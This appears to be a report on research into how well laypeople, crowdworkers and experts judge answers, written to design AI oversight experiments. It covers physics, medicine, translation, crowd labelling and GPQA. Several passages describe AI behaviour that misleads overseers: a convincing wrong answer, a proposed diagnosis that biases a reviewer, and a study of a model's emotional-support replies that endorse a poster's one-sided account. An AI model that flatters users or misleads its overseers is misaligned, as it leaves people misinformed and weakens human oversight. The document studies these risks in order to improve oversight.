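Another of Chi and colleagues' experiments suggests why a novice would miss such mistakes. They gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about problems with a sloping plane. One novice listed the angle, the mass of the block and the kinds of friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. Several of the novice's remarks, written as rules, had an "if" but no "then". For example, the novice knew that it mattered whether the block was at rest, but not what to do about it. One expert started with the laws and said when each applies. Somebody with only the novice's knowledge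 can check that a solution mentions friction or energy, but not that the law it uses applies to the problem.

That last step is an inference, since nobody in the study checked a solution. A novice might also do better than this inference suggests if someone pointed out the comparison with free fall, which takes very little physics to follow. Irving and Askell hoped that an honest debater would give a lay judge this kind of help.

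### How sharp is the contrast?

Neither group in the sorting study closely matches the people in an oversight experiment. The "experts" were advanced students, and the "novices" had passed a course in the subject, so a lay overseer would know less than the novices did.

The result also depends on which problems are on the cards. If every energy problem in the set had a spring in it and no other problem did, a person sorting by springs and a person sorting by energy would make the same pile. If the researchers pair the same objects with different laws, the two sorters will disagree as much as possible. The second set of problems was designed this way, so it shows that novices can be misled by appearances but not how often ordinary problems would mislead them. Many researchers have used card sorting since. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*,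 credits the original study with firmly establishing that novices go by surface features and experts by deep structure.

Later work suggests that experts and novices differ less sharply than that idea implies. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people to decide whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts mostly relied on principles but did clearly worse when surface features interfered. Novices mostly relied on surface features, though they could use principles.

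In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh returned to sorting with three introductory classes of over a hundred students each. Some students sorted like physics graduate students, so the two groups overlapped. Their conference paper, *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, contrasts these findings with those of Chi and colleagues, although one of its problem sets included problems from the original study. With eight people in each group, Chi and colleagues could hardly have measured how widely students vary.

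Two people who have both taken a physics course, or who both have physics degrees, may understand the same problem quite differently. When recruiting judges, it is therefore safer to test each person's unassisted accuracy than to infer it from their education.

### Working forward and working backward

Experts and novices may also take the steps in different orders. A solver working backward on the second rope problem starts from the speed, the quantity to be found. The solver looks for a formula that contains speed, finds that it also requires the acceleration, and looks for a way to get that. A solver working forward starts from the masses and the height and derives what follows from them until reaching the speed.

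Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980), in *Models of competence in solving physics problems*, wrote two computer programs, one to imitate more competent solvers and one to imitate less competent ones. The programs differed mainly in how they chose the next principle and how automatically they applied it. They accounted well for the order in which people used principles in problems about motion and forces. In this line of research, experts on familiar problems tend to work forward and novices backward. Chi and colleagues connect this with sorting, because once an expert has recognised a problem as one about energy, the general form of the equation is settled and what the question asks for matters less.

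However, the direction of reasoning does not reliably indicate expertise. Experts return to working backward when a problem is hard or unfamiliar. Trafton and Reiser report that novices who wrote LISP programs with a graphical tool tended to reason forward, from the input towards the goal.

Anyone who checks an answer, expert or novice, starts with the conclusion and has to work backward from it. Experiments on medical diagnosis give some idea of how people might do this.

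### Doctors inside and outside their speciality

In the 1970s two research groups watched experienced doctors and students examine people who were playing patients. They expected to find a method that distinguished the good diagnosticians, but according to Norman, everybody used much the same method, thinking of several possible diagnoses within minutes and then collecting information for and against them. The experts thought of better diagnoses, but not more of them or sooner. Performance on one case was also a poor predictor of performance on the next, with typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3. If the same is true of judging, a handful of questions will give a very poor estimate of how good an overseer is, even within one field.

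Patel and Groen (1986) asked seven cardiologists to diagnose a written case and explain what was happening in the patient's body. Those who got the diagnosis right reasoned purely forward, from the findings to their causes. Those who got it wrong either mixed this with backward reasoning, in which they started from a general hypothesis and tried to fit the findings to it, or produced irrelevant rules. The sample is again small, and the study doesn't establish whether forward reasoning led to the correct diagnosis or resulted from it, since doctors who already recognised the disease had no need to work backward.

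In *Domain Specificity and Knowledge Utilization in Diagnostic Explanation*, Patel, Arocha and Groen gave the same case to six cardiologists, six psychiatrists and six surgeons, and counted how many in each group explained each part of it. The patient was a 27-year-old man with a high fever and chills who was short of breath on the stairs and had briefly lost the sight in one eye. He had puncture wounds on his arm and told the doctors that a cat had bitten him. The correct diagnosis was acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart, probably from injecting drugs with a dirty needle.

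| Part of the case | Cardiologists (of 6) | Psychiatrists (of 6) | Surgeons (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug injection | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Infection | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Sudden onset | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Leaking heart valve | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Clots or debris carried to the eye and kidneys | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The doctors explained what they knew from their own work. One psychiatrist put everything down to stress and a toxic reaction to drugs, including the fever and the bleeding in the eye, and never mentioned the heart. That account is coherent, and it covers several of the findings. A reader who did not know that the heart mattered would have no reason to reject it. The cardiologists had gaps too, as only one of them explained the sudden onset, even though missing it could lead to the wrong treatment and endanger the patient's life. (A doctor may of course notice something and not bother to explain it.)

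In *Specificity of Expertise in Clinical Reasoning*, Joseph and Patel (1986) gave a hormone case to four endocrinologists, who specialise in such cases, and five cardiologists. The doctors read it on a screen one sentence at a time and said what they thought after each. The patient had an underactive thyroid, caused by an autoimmune disease, and a cough medicine had brought her close to a coma. All five cardiologists recognised the underactive thyroid. Three recognised that it had become severe, but none of them mentioned the approaching coma, and only one named the autoimmune disease. Joseph and Patel analysed only one cardiologist's reasoning closely. That cardiologist raised many possibilities without ruling them out, and sometimes dropped an idea and took it up again at the next sentence.

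These cardiologists worked in an adjacent field of medicine and had far more relevant training than a physicist judging a legal answer would have. Their diagnoses were more vague than wrong. If they had been checking someone else's answer, they might well have accepted "underactive thyroid" as complete and sent the patient home. They might also have recognised the right answer if they had seen it in full, but the study did not test this.

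Incomplete reasoning is not a sure sign of a bad answer either. One endocrinologist identified all three parts of the diagnosis along the way but did not report them when asked for a final diagnosis. *Data-Driven Hypothesis Generation in Clinical Research*, which summarises work by Patel's group, notes that experts usually skip steps in their reasoning. Some of what they skip may be tacit knowledge. A lay overseer who marks down every answer with a missing step would therefore mark down some experts' answers.

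### When the answer comes first

Norman, Brooks and colleagues taught psychology undergraduates to read electrocardiograms, the traces that show the heart's electrical activity. One group had to list a trace's features before diagnosing it, while the other had to attempt a diagnosis first and then find features that supported it. The diagnosis-first group was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the features-first group. Part of the difference was due to memory, because the features-first group had to give the trace back after listing its features. When they could keep it, their accuracy rose to 49.4%, still below the other group's 61.9%.

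Having a hypothesis in mind made it easier for these novices to see what was on the page. That is encouraging for people who check answers, since the answer gives them a hypothesis to start from. But the students came up with the hypothesis themselves, and a wrong hypothesis from somebody else might also lead people to see things that are not there. Norman and Brooks describe a radiology experiment in which the film bag came with a patient history that suggested disease. Readers then saw about 50% more features on both abnormal and normal films. An AI's proposed diagnosis could likewise make an overseer think the evidence supports it.

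### Unfamiliar words and familiar ones

The endocarditis case includes an "early diastolic murmur", a "collapsing" pulse and a blood pressure of 110/40. A layperson will probably get stuck on the first term, which a dictionary can explain as a sound the heart makes early in the phase when it relaxes and fills. But they could look up every word in the case and still not reach a diagnosis, because the definitions don't explain that this sound, together with a normal upper and a low lower blood pressure, points to a leaking valve.

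Physics problems separate these two difficulties, because most of the words in them are ordinary. Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them decide how hard each of 20 problems was. The two groups circled largely the same words, though the graduate students circled fewer. In the experiments where people said aloud how they would approach a problem, the experts talked about things the text didn't mention, such as "before and after" or the absence of outside forces, which they had inferred from phrases like "neglecting friction". The novices named friction, gravity and pulleys.

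Familiar words can mislead novices. The undergraduate who sorted the second set of problems put two of them in a pile called "Conservation of Energy". Both were stated in terms of energy, but the main law needed for each was conservation of momentum. Chi and colleagues had included both as a trap. Similarly, an answer can seem relevant to a novice because it uses the vocabulary of the question.

Readers who see unfamiliar words can at least tell that they lack the expertise to judge the text. If an AI rewrites the endocarditis case in plain English, more people will follow each sentence, and some will catch contradictions that the jargon had hidden, but they still won't know which findings belong together. If Collins and Evans are right about clear explanations, plain wording might raise readers' confidence more than their accuracy. An experiment on plainer AI explanations should therefore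 measure both.

### Do novices know what they don't know?

Lay overseers would be much more useful if they knew when to ask for help. Many people believe that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most because they lack the skill to notice their own mistakes. This is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger. The usual evidence is a graph that compares where people rank on a test with where they think they rank. People at the bottom guess far too high, and people at the top guess somewhat too low.

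Simple arithmetic can produce such a graph without the supposed cause. If test takers have no idea how well they did but tend to think they are above average, they might all guess that they beat 60% of the others. The bottom quarter, who beat about 12% on average, would then overrate themselves by 48 points, and the top quarter, who beat about 88%, would underrate themselves by 28. The worst performers would look especially deluded on the graph, even though everyone was equally ignorant of how well they did.

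Luck has a similar effect. Some of the people who score lowest on a test just had a bad day, and their higher opinion of themselves may be correct. Researchers can reduce this problem by using one test to sort people into groups and another to measure how far their self-estimates are from their scores.

These objections challenge the explanation that lack of skill itself takes away the insight. They do not show that people at the bottom know where they rank, and in the imaginary example those people have no idea.

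An average rank is also the wrong measure for oversight. Calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right, is better but not enough. An overseer who judges 100 answers, says "60% sure" every time and gets 60 right is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence doesn't show which 40 verdicts an expert should recheck. Overseers' confidence is useful only if it is lower when they are wrong than when they are right.

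The medical studies offer mixed hints about whether doctors notice when they are outside their field. Joseph and Patel's cardiologists gave general diagnoses with a list of alternatives, which suggests that they did notice. The psychiatrist who blamed drugs and stress gave no sign in the explanation that anything was missing. Neither study measured how confident the doctors were, so we can't tell whether they were unsure about the parts they got wrong.

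### From solving to judging

These experiments measured how well people remember, sort, explain and diagnose, not how well they judge a finished solution. There are reasons to expect either a smaller or a larger gap between experts and novices on that task.

A solution gives novices the principle, which is what they find hardest to produce. Hardiman and colleagues found that novices can use principles, so some may be able to follow a correct argument they would never have thought of. Many answers are also easier to check than to find. For example, one can put a number back into an equation to see if it fits, though one can't check a diagnosis this way. But a wrong solution confidently presents a wrong principle, and the novice has to notice that it does not apply. The novices in the sloping-plane interviews lacked the knowledge to do this.

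This literature has few direct tests of judging. One is Collins's small 2015 test with gravitational-wave questions. Norman and Brooks ran a related test, asking dermatologists to predict which cases their colleagues would get wrong. The dermatologists predicted between 11 and 60% of the errors. One reason may be that about 40% of dermatologists' mistakes, like those of general practitioners and trainees, were on typical-looking cases, where nobody would expect them. Predicting a mistake is harder than spotting one, so we can't infer from these figures how many errors the dermatologists would have caught. The results do suggest that an expert reviewer who rechecks only the difficult-looking cases will miss many mistakes.

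A more direct experiment would give laypeople, students and experts the same worked solutions, some of them flawed, and ask each person whether the solution is correct, how confident they are, and where any mistake is. The last question would help show whether someone rejected a wrong answer for a bad reason. For example, someone who rejects the landing speed of 8.9 m/s because "real pulleys have friction" has given the right verdict, but would probably reject the correct answer of 4 m/s too.

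## Crowdworkers and experts labelling the same material

Computer scientists have often had laypeople and experts judge the same material, mainly because expert judgements are expensive. A program that learns to recognise sad headlines, or signs of fluid in a lung, needs many labelled examples. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for a few cents each, can supply labels quickly, and researchers compare these with specialists' labels for the same items. Crowdworkers judge something already in front of them, as a lay overseer would, whereas the physics students and doctors in the laboratory studies mostly had to work out an answer themselves.

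In most of these comparisons, the "correct" label is the one other experts gave. A crowd that scores 85% has agreed with those experts 85% of the time, and how much that means depends on how well the experts agree with one another.

### Four crowdworkers for one expert

In the best-known early comparison, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues collected ten labels per item on five language tasks that experts had already done. The labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people sign up for small paid tasks, and all 21,690 cost about 26 dollars.

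In one task, Snow and colleagues compared expert and crowdworker ratings of 100 news headlines for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and for how positive or negative each headline was overall. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. On the six emotions, one expert's ratings correlated 0.58 with those of the other experts, and one crowdworker's correlated 0.42. When crowdworkers' ratings were averaged, it took two crowdworkers to match an expert on anger, disgust or sadness, seven on joy and nine on surprise. Over all the scales together, it took about four. On fear, even ten fell slightly short, at 0.69 against 0.71.

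The experts were fairly easy to match here, since they did not agree very closely with one another and recognizing a sad headline does not take years of training. The crowd also did well on tasks with clearer answers. When crowdworkers judged whether one sentence follows from another, a vote of ten agreed with the expert labels 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of such items.

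Another task was to say whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The crowd's vote differed from the expert label on only one of 177 sentences. That sentence began "The Egyptian president", but the expert label was "head of a company", which nine of the ten crowdworkers had voted against. Any reader can see that the expert label was wrong. If the experts had made a similar mistake about a drug interaction, the crowd's correct answer might have been counted as an error without anyone noticing.

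### Why a vote helps, and when it hurts

Suppose five people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = 10\,p^3(1-p)^2 + 5\,p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

If five independent voters are each right with probability $p = 0.7$, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With $p = 0.4$ they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the majority is right only 32% of the time, less often than a single voter. With 25 voters, the majority is right 98% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second. Majority voting amplifies whichever way people lean, so it helps only on questions where most of them lean toward the right answer.

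People's average accuracy doesn't show which questions mislead most of them. Suppose that 80 of 100 questions are straightforward and 20 are misleading, and that each voter is right on 80% of the straightforward ones and 30% of the misleading ones, or 70% overall. A majority vote of five people is then right on 94% of the straightforward questions and 16% of the misleading ones, or 79% overall. The simple formula, which assumes 70% accuracy on every question, gives 84%. Adding voters never raises the total to 81%, and with a very large crowd it settles at 80%, because the majority gets every misleading question wrong.

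This matters for oversight because the misleading questions may be the ones on which an AI gives a convincing wrong answer. If so, pooling lay judges' answers would raise their overall accuracy but lower their catch rate. Goldman's followers shared errors because they copied a leader, but people who never meet can also share errors if they all lack the same knowledge or have all read the same bad explanation from an AI.

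### Estimating who is reliable

A simple majority vote counts a careless rater's label as much as a careful rater's. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates together with the true labels, without an answer key. In an invented example, five raters read ten sentences and say whether each one states that a drug treats a disease.

| Rater | Sentences 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
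|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Ben | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Cal | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Dee | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Eve | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

1. Start with the majority's labels. That makes sentences 1–4 and 10 a "yes" and the other five a "no".
2. Work out each rater's error rates against these provisional labels, separately for "yes" and "no" sentences. Ann and Ben each missed one "yes" out of five and made no mistakes on the "no" sentences. Cal, Dee and Eve missed no "yes", but wrongly said "yes" to two, three and two of the five "no" sentences.
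3. Use the error rates to work out how probable each label is. For sentence 10, if the truth is "yes", the chance of getting these five answers is $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.04$. If it is "no", the chance is $1 \times 1 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.096$. The two labels are equally common so far, so "no" has a probability of $0.096/0.136$, or 71%. The other sentences keep their labels.
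4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle. After the second round, "no" is 98% probable for sentence 10.

The method overrules a three-to-two majority because Cal, Dee and Eve say "yes" too easily, so their "yes" counts for little.

The calculation in step 3 multiplies the raters' chances together, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent given the true label. Suppose Cal, Dee and Eve have picked up the same wrong rule. They say "yes" to sentences 8, 9 and 10, which should be "no", and judge everything else correctly. The majority then labels seven sentences "yes". Measured against those labels, Cal, Dee and Eve appear perfect, while Ann and Ben appear to miss three of the seven. Later rounds don't correct this, so the method ends up assigning complete certainty to three wrong labels and ranking the two best raters last. Recruiting more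 people who follow the wrong rule would make the problem worse.

Snow and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each crowdworker's error rates on items with expert labels. In the simplest version of their approach, the vote of someone who is right a share $a$ of the time has weight $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. That weight is 2.2 for a person who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% worker outvotes five 60% workers. The full version raised accuracy by about 4 points on the sentence-inference task and 3.4 on a task about the order of events. They also cite Albert and Dodd, who reviewed methods for medical diagnosis that use no trusted labels and stressed the importance of having some, but no such labels exist for a question beyond every expert.

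### What translators see and crowds miss

Translation is a good test of whether a judge's knowledge matters, because a fluent sentence can misstate the original. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) compared ten translations of the same news texts from English into German, and ten from Chinese into English. People wrote three of the German versions and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest. Professional translators marked every error they found, and their judgments served as the reference. Crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals scored the same passages from 0 to 6.

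The professionals who gave scores put every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd's performance depended on the language. Ten translations make 45 pairs, and the crowd's average scores put 41 of the German pairs in the same order as the reference. For translations from Chinese, only 27 pairs matched, and guessing would match 22 or 23. The crowd also ranked one of the two human translations from Chinese seventh. It saw smaller differences between the German translations than the professionals did. Its averages ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while theirs ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

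One of the human translations into German was a paraphrase that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. Professionals ranked it third, ahead of all the machine translations, but crowdworkers ranked it fifth, behind two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easy to check. If so, collecting more votes would not remove the error, because the crowdworkers share the preference that causes it.

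The crowd gave one score per passage and the professionals three, so some of the crowd's trouble with Chinese may be noise, although averaging over 2,000 passages should remove most of it. The official rankings from the translation contest that supplied the texts were even worse for Chinese, correlating negatively with the reference. But the crowdworkers who produced those rankings compared each output with a human translation and did not see the Chinese text, so the result partly reflects the task they were given.

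*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes similar results from an earlier study by Castilho and colleagues involving 11 languages. Crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little. Castilho and colleagues suggested that the crowdworkers missed subtle differences and accepted translations they found hard to improve.

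### Stories, and guessing who wrote them

Crowds can also do badly when no special knowledge seems to be involved. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had crowdworkers and three English teachers rate short stories on a scale from 1 to 5. People wrote 200 of the stories, and the other 200 came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose stories soon strayed from the prompt. Crowdworkers rated the human stories on three different days, which is why the table gives ranges for those ratings.

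| Raters | Coherence, human / GPT-2 | Relevance to the prompt, human / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one kind of story only | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 |
| Crowdworkers, both kinds side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 |

Crowdworkers who saw only human-written stories or only GPT-2's barely distinguished the two kinds, while the teachers clearly preferred the human ones. When crowdworkers saw the stories side by side, much of the difference appeared in their ratings without any training. They could evidently tell that GPT-2's stories were worse, but had lacked a standard to judge them by when they saw only one kind. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most crowdworkers rated only one or two.

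Many crowdworkers also hardly read the stories. One typically spent 13 seconds on each, about a quarter of the time the fastest teacher took. Karpinska and colleagues tried excluding every crowdworker whose median time was under 40 seconds, which removed about 42% of the ratings on average. On one day, this raised the human stories' coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, almost the teachers' figure. Much of the apparent difference in expertise was therefore due to crowdworkers paying less attention.

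The teachers were not perfectly consistent either. Two of them met to discuss 60 ratings on which they had disagreed most, but rated the stories again before the discussion. In about a fifth of cases, one of them disagreed with their own earlier rating. Discussion settled about 80% of the disagreements, and the rest were due to differences in how strict the teachers were.

Judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a different task, because the correct answer doesn't depend on experts. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave this task to 780 crowdworkers, using stories, news articles and recipes. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when it was the stronger GPT-3. In a sample of their explanations, they commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as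 often as on content, and different workers cited the same feature as evidence for opposite conclusions. Brief training with instructions or worked examples raised accuracy with GPT-3 to 55% at most.

Some people have since become very good at recognising AI-written text without any lessons. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired four people who rarely or never used language models for writing and five who often did. On a first batch of 60 articles, the frequent users recognised 92.7% of the AI's articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones as AI. The others recognised 56.7% and mislabelled about half of the human ones. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, compared with the frequent users' 4.4, so anyone relying on those ratings would have had almost no warning that their labels were much less accurate.

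A majority vote of the five frequent users misclassified one of 300 articles. One user recognised none of the 30 articles written by AI to sound human, but the vote was still right on all 30 because the other four did not share this weakness and each recognised at least 26. The groups are tiny, though, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because they resembled a first participant who had done almost perfectly. The groups are also hard to compare with Clark and colleagues' crowdworkers, because newer models' text has stylistic patterns, such as overused words, that GPT-3's may not have had.

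### Rating the output of newer models

Recent studies often report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

If two raters each label 90% of items "fine" at random, they will agree on 82% of items. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had readers compare short passages by AI models and by trained writers, both imitating a well-known author. The readers were 28 people from top US creative writing programmes and 516 other people with a college education. When the AI worked only from instructions and examples, the reported odds imply that the trained readers preferred its writing in about 27% of pairs and the general readers in about 57%.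 The general readers hardly agreed with one another (kappa 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained readers), but their choices leaned slightly towards the AI, so a larger sample would make that preference more certain rather than bring it into line with the trained readers' preference.

The trained readers had also written the human passages, although nobody judged their own. Loyalty to human writers can't fully explain their verdict, because they preferred the AI's writing in 58% of pairs once the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works. The general readers then preferred it in 70%. This study shows that the choice of judge can reverse a result, but not that the general readers were mistaken, because there is no fact about which passage is better.

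*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional support, comes closer to addressing whether laypeople miss something. It examined whether GPT-5.6's replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit endorsed the poster's version of events, for example by agreeing that a friend was to blame. Two raters with clinical training coded 60 replies, and 94 laypeople coded the same replies and 30 more, with about three laypeople coding each reply.

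The lay majority found 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. With so few instances, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The laypeople also rated replies as equally helpful whether the model had been told to act as a friend or as a therapist, even though the friend role made it endorse more. They were reading someone else's exchange, and a person in distress might respond differently, as might a patient rating an AI's medical advice.

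But the experts also found endorsement hard to judge. They agreed about it less than about any other quality, with a kappa of 0.40, and the laypeople's average agreed with the experts' average about as well, at 0.41. Averages are steadier than single ratings, so this comparison favours the laypeople. The gap was clearer on whether a reply soothes, where the experts reached 0.80 with each other and the lay average reached 0.53 with the expert average. The count of 18 out of 30 covers only the endorsement cases on which the experts agreed.

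In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts answer 21 questions about 200 conversations in which one person supports another. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was typically 0.58, but it was 0.76 on whether a reply explores the other person's feelings and 0.29 on whether it communicates an understanding of them. The experts agreed more on questions about visible behaviour than on questions about what somebody meant.

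If crowdworkers disagreed with experts only because some questions were hard, they would agree with the experts most where the experts agreed among themselves. Kumar and colleagues found little sign of this. Across the questions, the correlation between crowdworkers' agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with one another was 0.17, compared with 0.67 when a language model did the labelling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar pattern with 165 US crowdworkers, who agreed less with the study's human coders than language models did on both easy and difficult texts. Difficulty alone does not explain that result, but inattention or a poor grasp of the definitions may.

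### Medical sentences and lung scans

Some medical labelling tasks require very little medical knowledge. In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017) showed people sentences from medical abstracts with two terms marked and asked how the sentence relates them, for example whether it says that a drug treats a disease. Fifteen crowdworkers read each sentence, for a total of 66 cents per sentence. The experts were third-year medical students, who had just taken a licensing exam and cost about 2 dollars per sentence.

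Dumitrache and colleagues scored each relation by dividing its votes by the square root of the sum of all the squared vote counts, instead of taking a simple majority. If ten people choose "treats" and five choose "prevents", "treats" scores $10/\sqrt{100+25}$, or 0.89. A low score marks the sentence as ambiguous. A program trained on the resulting crowd labels did as well as one trained on the students' labels.

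Only one student labelled each of the 975 sentences in the comparison, so "expert quality" here means the quality of one student's reading. Labellers could also find the answer in the sentence itself. Someone who has never heard of typhus can see that a sentence says antibiotics treat it, but may not know whether that is true. Dumitrache and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study by Zhai and colleagues, in which crowd and expert labels did not differ significantly for picking out the drugs named in descriptions of clinical trials.

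Medical images are a harder test. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) had users of a phone app classify short lung ultrasound clips as showing no B-lines, separate B-lines or merged B-lines. B-lines are bright streaks that run down from the lung's surface and are a sign of congestion. The users competed for small cash prizes, and on many clips the app showed them the right answer after they had responded.

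Six specialists also labelled 198 test clips, and their majority vote served as the reference. The crowd's vote matched it on 87.9% of clips, while the specialists averaged 85.0%, with individual scores from 77.2% to 90.9%. This comparison favours the specialists because each of them helped set the reference. When Duggan and colleagues compared each specialist with the majority of the other five, the specialists' average fell to 80.8%, and the crowd scored 87.4% on the same basis.

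These numbers are respectable for specialists but less impressive than they look, because 70% of the clips had no B-lines and a person who always answered "none" would score 70%. The specialists and the crowd both had the most trouble with separate B-lines. Because the experts disagree this much, the expertise gap on this task is negative, so the share of the gap closed is meaningless.

The study shows that feedback, filtering and voting can together produce labels that a panel of specialists would mostly accept, with as few as seven opinions per clip. It doesn't show that laypeople read scans better than specialists. The crowd's vote was compared with single specialists, and a vote of several specialists would probably have beaten most of its members too. Only 114 of the 426 users counted towards the crowd's labels, because the app ignored anyone who had recently scored below 80%. More than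 half of those 114 had medical experience, and they supplied 65% of the opinions that counted. The crowd had also practised on 195 clips labelled by the same six specialists who later set the test, so part of its score may reflect how well it had learned their habits.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest a more careful way to decide whether one kind of rater can replace another. Their test estimates how often the replacement's label is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen member of a small human group. They designed it for language models, but a similar test could be used on crowdworkers, and it would avoid treating the majority's label as the truth.

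### Does missing knowledge explain the results?

Crowds may match experts on tasks that depend on perception or take only minutes to learn, and fall short on tasks that need background knowledge. This fits the results above, where crowds matched experts on the ultrasound clips, the word "president" and the medical sentences, but fell short on the translations from Chinese.

Other results are harder to explain by a lack of special knowledge. Crowdworkers gave good marks to stories that plainly ignored their prompts, until they had something to compare them with. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a study that found repetition very hard for crowdworkers to assess, though anyone can notice that a text repeats itself. A few minutes of training hardly improved recognition of AI-written text, which is largely a matter of noticing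 familiar patterns.

The studies also differ in ways that have nothing to do with knowledge.

| Task | Crowd opinions per item | Feedback during the work | Crowd compared with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "president" | 10 | No | Same labels, after one expert error was corrected |
| Medical sentences | 15 | No | Equally useful for training a program |
| Lung ultrasound | 7 were enough | Yes | Above the average specialist |
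| Chinese–English translation | 1 | No | Ranking close to chance |
| Stories, one kind at a time | 3 | No | Hardly told good from bad |
| Endorsement in AI replies | About 3 | No | Missed 12 of 30 |

The crowds that did well on these tasks gave more opinions per item, so the number of votes, rather than knowledge, could explain most of the results in the table. The best evidence against that explanation comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, in which general readers leaned the opposite way from trained readers, and more votes would not have changed that.

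Based on the voting arithmetic, a better dividing line seems to be between scattered errors and shared ones. Inattention mostly scatters errors, so researchers can reduce its effect by collecting more votes and dropping people who rush. Missing knowledge is more likely to lead everyone to the same wrong answer, such as the literal translation. This is an inference from average scores, and showing it directly would require data on how often crowdworkers make the same mistake on the same item.

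An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only the question and keeping the crowd, the number of votes and the amount of feedback the same. Everyone would see the same lung scans. Half would say whether there are B-lines, and the other half would read a short case history and say whether an infection or a failing heart is the more likely cause. If the explanation is knowledge, the first group should catch up with the specialists after some practice, while the second should stay behind however many votes the researchers pool.

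## Question sets with measured lay and expert scores

A sandwiching experiment needs questions that experts get right and lay people get wrong. The labelling studies mostly used material that somebody already wanted labelled, and on the lung scans the expertise gap was even negative. Other researchers write questions to produce a gap, then pay experts and lay people to answer them. The best-known such set is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

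### Hard to look up

A specialist wrote each question with one right answer and three wrong ones, and explained the right one. A second specialist in the same field answered the question and commented on it, and the writer could revise it before a third specialist tried it. Then three skilled people from other fields tried it with access to the web. They could earn large bonuses for right answers and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their mistakes. The set cost about $120,000 to make.

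Rein and colleagues reported that the non-experts got 34% of the questions right and the experts 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect. The experts had disagreed with the question writer 35% of the time, and in about a quarter of those cases they said how they had gone wrong. Counting these cases as agreement gives

$$0.65 + 0.25 \times 0.35 \approx 0.74$$

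Specialists score 65% on the test, and 74% is a rough estimate of the share of questions with an answer that specialists accept. The other 26% are a mix of faulty questions and mistakes the experts did not notice.

The share of the gap between lay and expert accuracy that gets closed depends on which of these figures the researchers use. Suppose lay people get 34% right alone and 50% with an AI's help. The help closes 52% of the gap if expert accuracy is 65%, 40% if it is 74%, and 24% if the researchers treat the answer key as an expert who scores 100%.

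GPQA's non-experts were experts in other fields, which makes them adjacent-domain overseers rather than laypeople. They tried one another's questions, so a physicist might face a chemistry question, as Epoch AI's *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed* describes. Laypeople could hardly score much lower, since random guessing among four options earns 25%, but they might be wrong for different reasons.
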